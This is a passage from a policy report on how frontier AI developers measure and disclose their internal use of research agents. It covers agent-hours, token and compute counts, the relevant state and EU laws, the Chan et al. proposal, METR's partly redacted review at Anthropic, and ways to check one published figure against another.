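| OpenAI | Ratio to human working time | Trend in researchers running four or more agents | Daily use per researcher at list prices, growth in output | None, apart from some training chips that moved between models |
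| Anthropic | Ratio to employees' hours | Single projects only | None | A snapshot of how it allocates compute |
| Google DeepMind | None | None | None | None |

Google has released the share of its new code that AI generates, which Chan and colleagues put at 50 percent in early 2026. This figure measures output across the whole company.

Anthropic proposes measuring how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how a company allocates its compute. It also published its own figures for these measurements.

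Nearly all of OpenAI's figures are ratios, per-person amounts or growth multiples. A ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to one human workday could describe an organization with 500 researchers or one with 5,000, but the larger one would need ten times the chips and have ten times as much work to check.

In its September post, OpenAI argued that it and other companies should be "required to publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI with little human help. It promised to keep reporting even without a requirement, within the limits of security and proprietary information. The post doesn't propose particular counts, a schedule or an inspector. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI asks governments to develop common ways to measure this progress. Without common measures, two companies could obey the same reporting rule and publish numbers that can't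 be compared.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The clause closest to AI research labor requires them to describe how they handle catastrophic risk from the internal use of their own models, as Chan and colleagues note. Developers must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A company could include agent counts in such a summary, but the law doesn't require it to.

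New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might well ask for agent logs or chip records, so of the three state laws, this one seems most likely to result in the counts being disclosed to an outsider, though not to the public.

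The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computing used to train them and to give that documentation to regulators on request. The Act's recitals include synthetic data generation in the total, so some internal inference counts. This covers the computing a model uses to write training text for its successor, but not the computing an agent uses to design the successor's training method.

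The state laws rely on frameworks that companies write themselves, and those frameworks define their thresholds for automated research by results. Anthropic's threshold is compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model that helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. A company can judge whether it has reached either threshold without counting agent-hours.

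### The proposal by Chan and colleagues

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of AI research automation and suggested who should collect which.

| Who | Purpose | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | See whether AI helps safety research as much as capabilities research | Tests on research tasks, staff surveys |
| Companies | See how automation affects oversight | AI's part in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, lists of what AI may do without approval |
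| Companies | Track how far automation has gone | Researcher headcount, compute distribution, capital share |
| Governments | Receive reports in confidence, possibly as industry totals | AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, compute distribution, capital share |
| Outside organizations | Estimate from public sources | Compute distribution, researcher headcount |

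Of the four counts in this report, the list includes only inference compute, as part of the compute distribution. Leaving out agent-hours is defensible because they depend so much on waiting time and model speed. The omission of tokens is odder, since a developer that bills customers by the token already has the software to count them.

Chan and colleagues also rate how sensitive each measure would be to disclose. They rate staff surveys as low and the capital share as moderate. They rate the compute distribution as high because it reveals both a company's resources relative to its rivals' and how productive its research is. A rival that learned a company had built a better model with a third of the experimental compute would know that a better method exists and roughly how much compute it saves, which would be a good reason to look for it. Many leading companies stopped disclosing even their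 pre-training compute in 2024.

A published percentage can still reveal roughly how much computing a company uses for research agents, if outsiders have estimated its total. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips in December 2025. If OpenAI had announced that its researchers' agents used 4 percent of its computing, anyone could have calculated that they used the equivalent of about 68,000 H100s.

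Industry totals protect companies better, but with so few companies, a total can still reveal roughly how much one of them uses. Suppose three developers use 60,000, 20,000 and 5,000 chips for internal inference, and a government publishes the total of 85,000. The middle company can subtract its own 20,000 and learn that its largest rival uses at most 65,000, which is within 9 percent of the true figure. Statistical agencies often withhold totals for this reason. A total also hides which company is growing, and that is probably what a government most needs to know, so the government would have to collect the separate figures even if it published only the total.

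### Openness and secrecy

METR, an outside organization, has already seen some of this data at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR employees spent eleven weeks there between August and October, with a combined time equal to about 2.5 full-time jobs. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage, but didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

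METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

That is partly a safety argument, because transparency meant to support a slower pace could have the opposite effect if it helps competitors move faster. But the same argument would justify withholding almost anything of commercial value, and a reader can't tell from a redaction whether the motive was safety or commercial advantage. METR did keep the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. I think any confidential arrangement should include at least that right.

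A company can also blur a conclusion when it only needs to keep the method secret. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. A reader of the public version could reasonably have guessed 1.3. The private version also mattered for judging risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

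The argument for publishing the counts is that outsiders have no substitute for them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. OpenAI argues on political grounds that people can't have a meaningful say in how AI develops unless they know where it is heading.

Leaving disclosure to the companies also lets their incentives affect the counts. A company that sells agents benefits from a high count, and Friar used OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 in an essay about why customers will spend more on AI. But Chan and colleagues warn that companies might also understate automation to avoid government intervention. Readers who don't know which incentive was stronger can't tell whether a count is too high or too low. A legal requirement wouldn't remove these incentives, but fixed definitions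 would give companies less room to act on them.

Published counts can also go out of date quickly. Chan and colleagues caution that many of their measures record automation that has already happened. At the monthly doubling Emberson estimated for OpenAI, a three-month-old figure is too low by a factor of eight, so an annual report would be nearly useless while growth stays anywhere near that fast.

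Companies seem to have a strong case for keeping chip counts secret, but a weak one for agent-hour ratios or token use per researcher. OpenAI has published each of these last two measures twice without obvious harm to itself. Companies could publish them every quarter and give the compute figures to a government in confidence.

### What a number needs beside it

Earlier sections showed that the choice of definition can double or halve a count. A reader needs seven details to use a published count. OpenAI's September post, the fullest disclosure at the time, gives about half of them.

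| Detail | What a company should state | OpenAI's September post |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as running | Whether hours include waiting for jobs, other agents or people | Missing |
| Subagents | Whether they are in the total | Clear for daily peaks, not for agent-workdays |
| Who counts as a researcher | Which staff, and how many | Anyone in the research organization, but no number |
| Median or total | Which one, with the average beside a median | Clear, but no average |
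| Price date | Which price list, and how it values unreleased models | Standard API prices, no date |
| Tools covered | A list, with the date when each joined the count | Most tools, no list |
| Purpose | Whether evaluations, monitors and bulk data generation are in the total | Missing for agent-workdays |

A company that adds a tool or changes its rule for waiting time should also recalculate at least one earlier month the new way.

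A company could meet all seven requirements in a paragraph as short as this invented example. On October 7, agents working for the company's 1,000 research staff, including engineers and managers, ran for a total of 40,000 hours. The hours include subagents but exclude time spent waiting for jobs, other agents or people. The agents wrote 4 billion tokens. The average researcher used $234 of tokens and the median $150, at September 1 list prices. The count covers the company's coding agent and research assistant, its only two agent tools, and excludes evaluations, monitors and synthetic data. The models ran on 288 Nvidia GB200 chips, or four racks.

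### Checking one count against another

Someone who wants to test that paragraph can start from the fact that a company's agents can't write more tokens than its chips can produce. If $n$ chips can each produce at most $r$ tokens a second, the daily total $T$ has to satisfy

$$T \le 86{,}400 \times n\,r$$

In Epoch AI's model of a rack running Kimi K2.6, 1,000 copies with records of 50,000 tokens produce about 55,000 tokens a second, or 764 per chip. At that rate, 288 chips could produce at most about 19 billion tokens a day, and the company reported 4 billion. A claim of 100 billion would have been impossible even if speculative decoding had tripled the limit to 57 billion. If the company had claimed 30 billion, an outsider would have had reason to ask about speculative decoding or similar techniques, because the chips could not have produced that many tokens without them.

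The other counts constrain one another too.

| Comparison | Calculation | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Hours and concurrency | 40,000 ÷ 24 | An average of 1,667 agents at once, so the peak can't be lower |
| Tokens and hours | 4 billion ÷ 40,000 | 100,000 tokens an hour, or 28 a second |
| Dollars and tokens | 80,000 sessions × $2.92 ÷ 1,000 people | An average of $234 a person, so the median can't exceed $468 |

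The last row assumes that every session resembles the earlier 50-step example and is billed at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. The median can't be more than twice the average because half the staff use at least the median amount. In the middle row, 28 tokens a second is plausible for a model that can write 80, since agents also spend time running commands. If the company had reported 20 billion tokens, each agent would have had to write 139 a second without stopping. Most likely, the company would have counted subagents' tokens but not their hours.

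OpenAI's October figures allow a rough check of this kind. If the $23,000 a day that Udinmwen reports for top researchers is the 90th percentile, the average researcher used at least $3,260 a day. Over 45.6 agent-hours, that is at least $71 an hour. At GPT-6 Astra's September prices and the token mix of the 50-step session, $71 buys about 490,000 output tokens, or 136 a second. No copy in Epoch AI's modeled rack runs that fast, even with only 100 copies on the rack, so the dollars and the hours may not cover the same work. Scripts could add many tokens and few recorded hours, or the hours could omit some subagents. Longer sessions would also narrow the gap, because more of the money would go to rereading.

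A company that wanted to mislead could make its own numbers agree with one another, but it would have more trouble making them agree with numbers from elsewhere. Outsiders can estimate a developer's total chips from the electrical power of its data centers, and a publicly traded company has to report its computing costs in audited accounts. The computing used for internal inference, training and serving customers has to fit within both totals.

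These limits are loose because internal inference is a small part of a company's computing. If it is about 5 percent, the company could report double or half the true figure without contradicting any public total. Only someone with access to the scheduling records could catch that. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organizations to collect data by a standard method. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and have them monitor measures such as its compute allocation.
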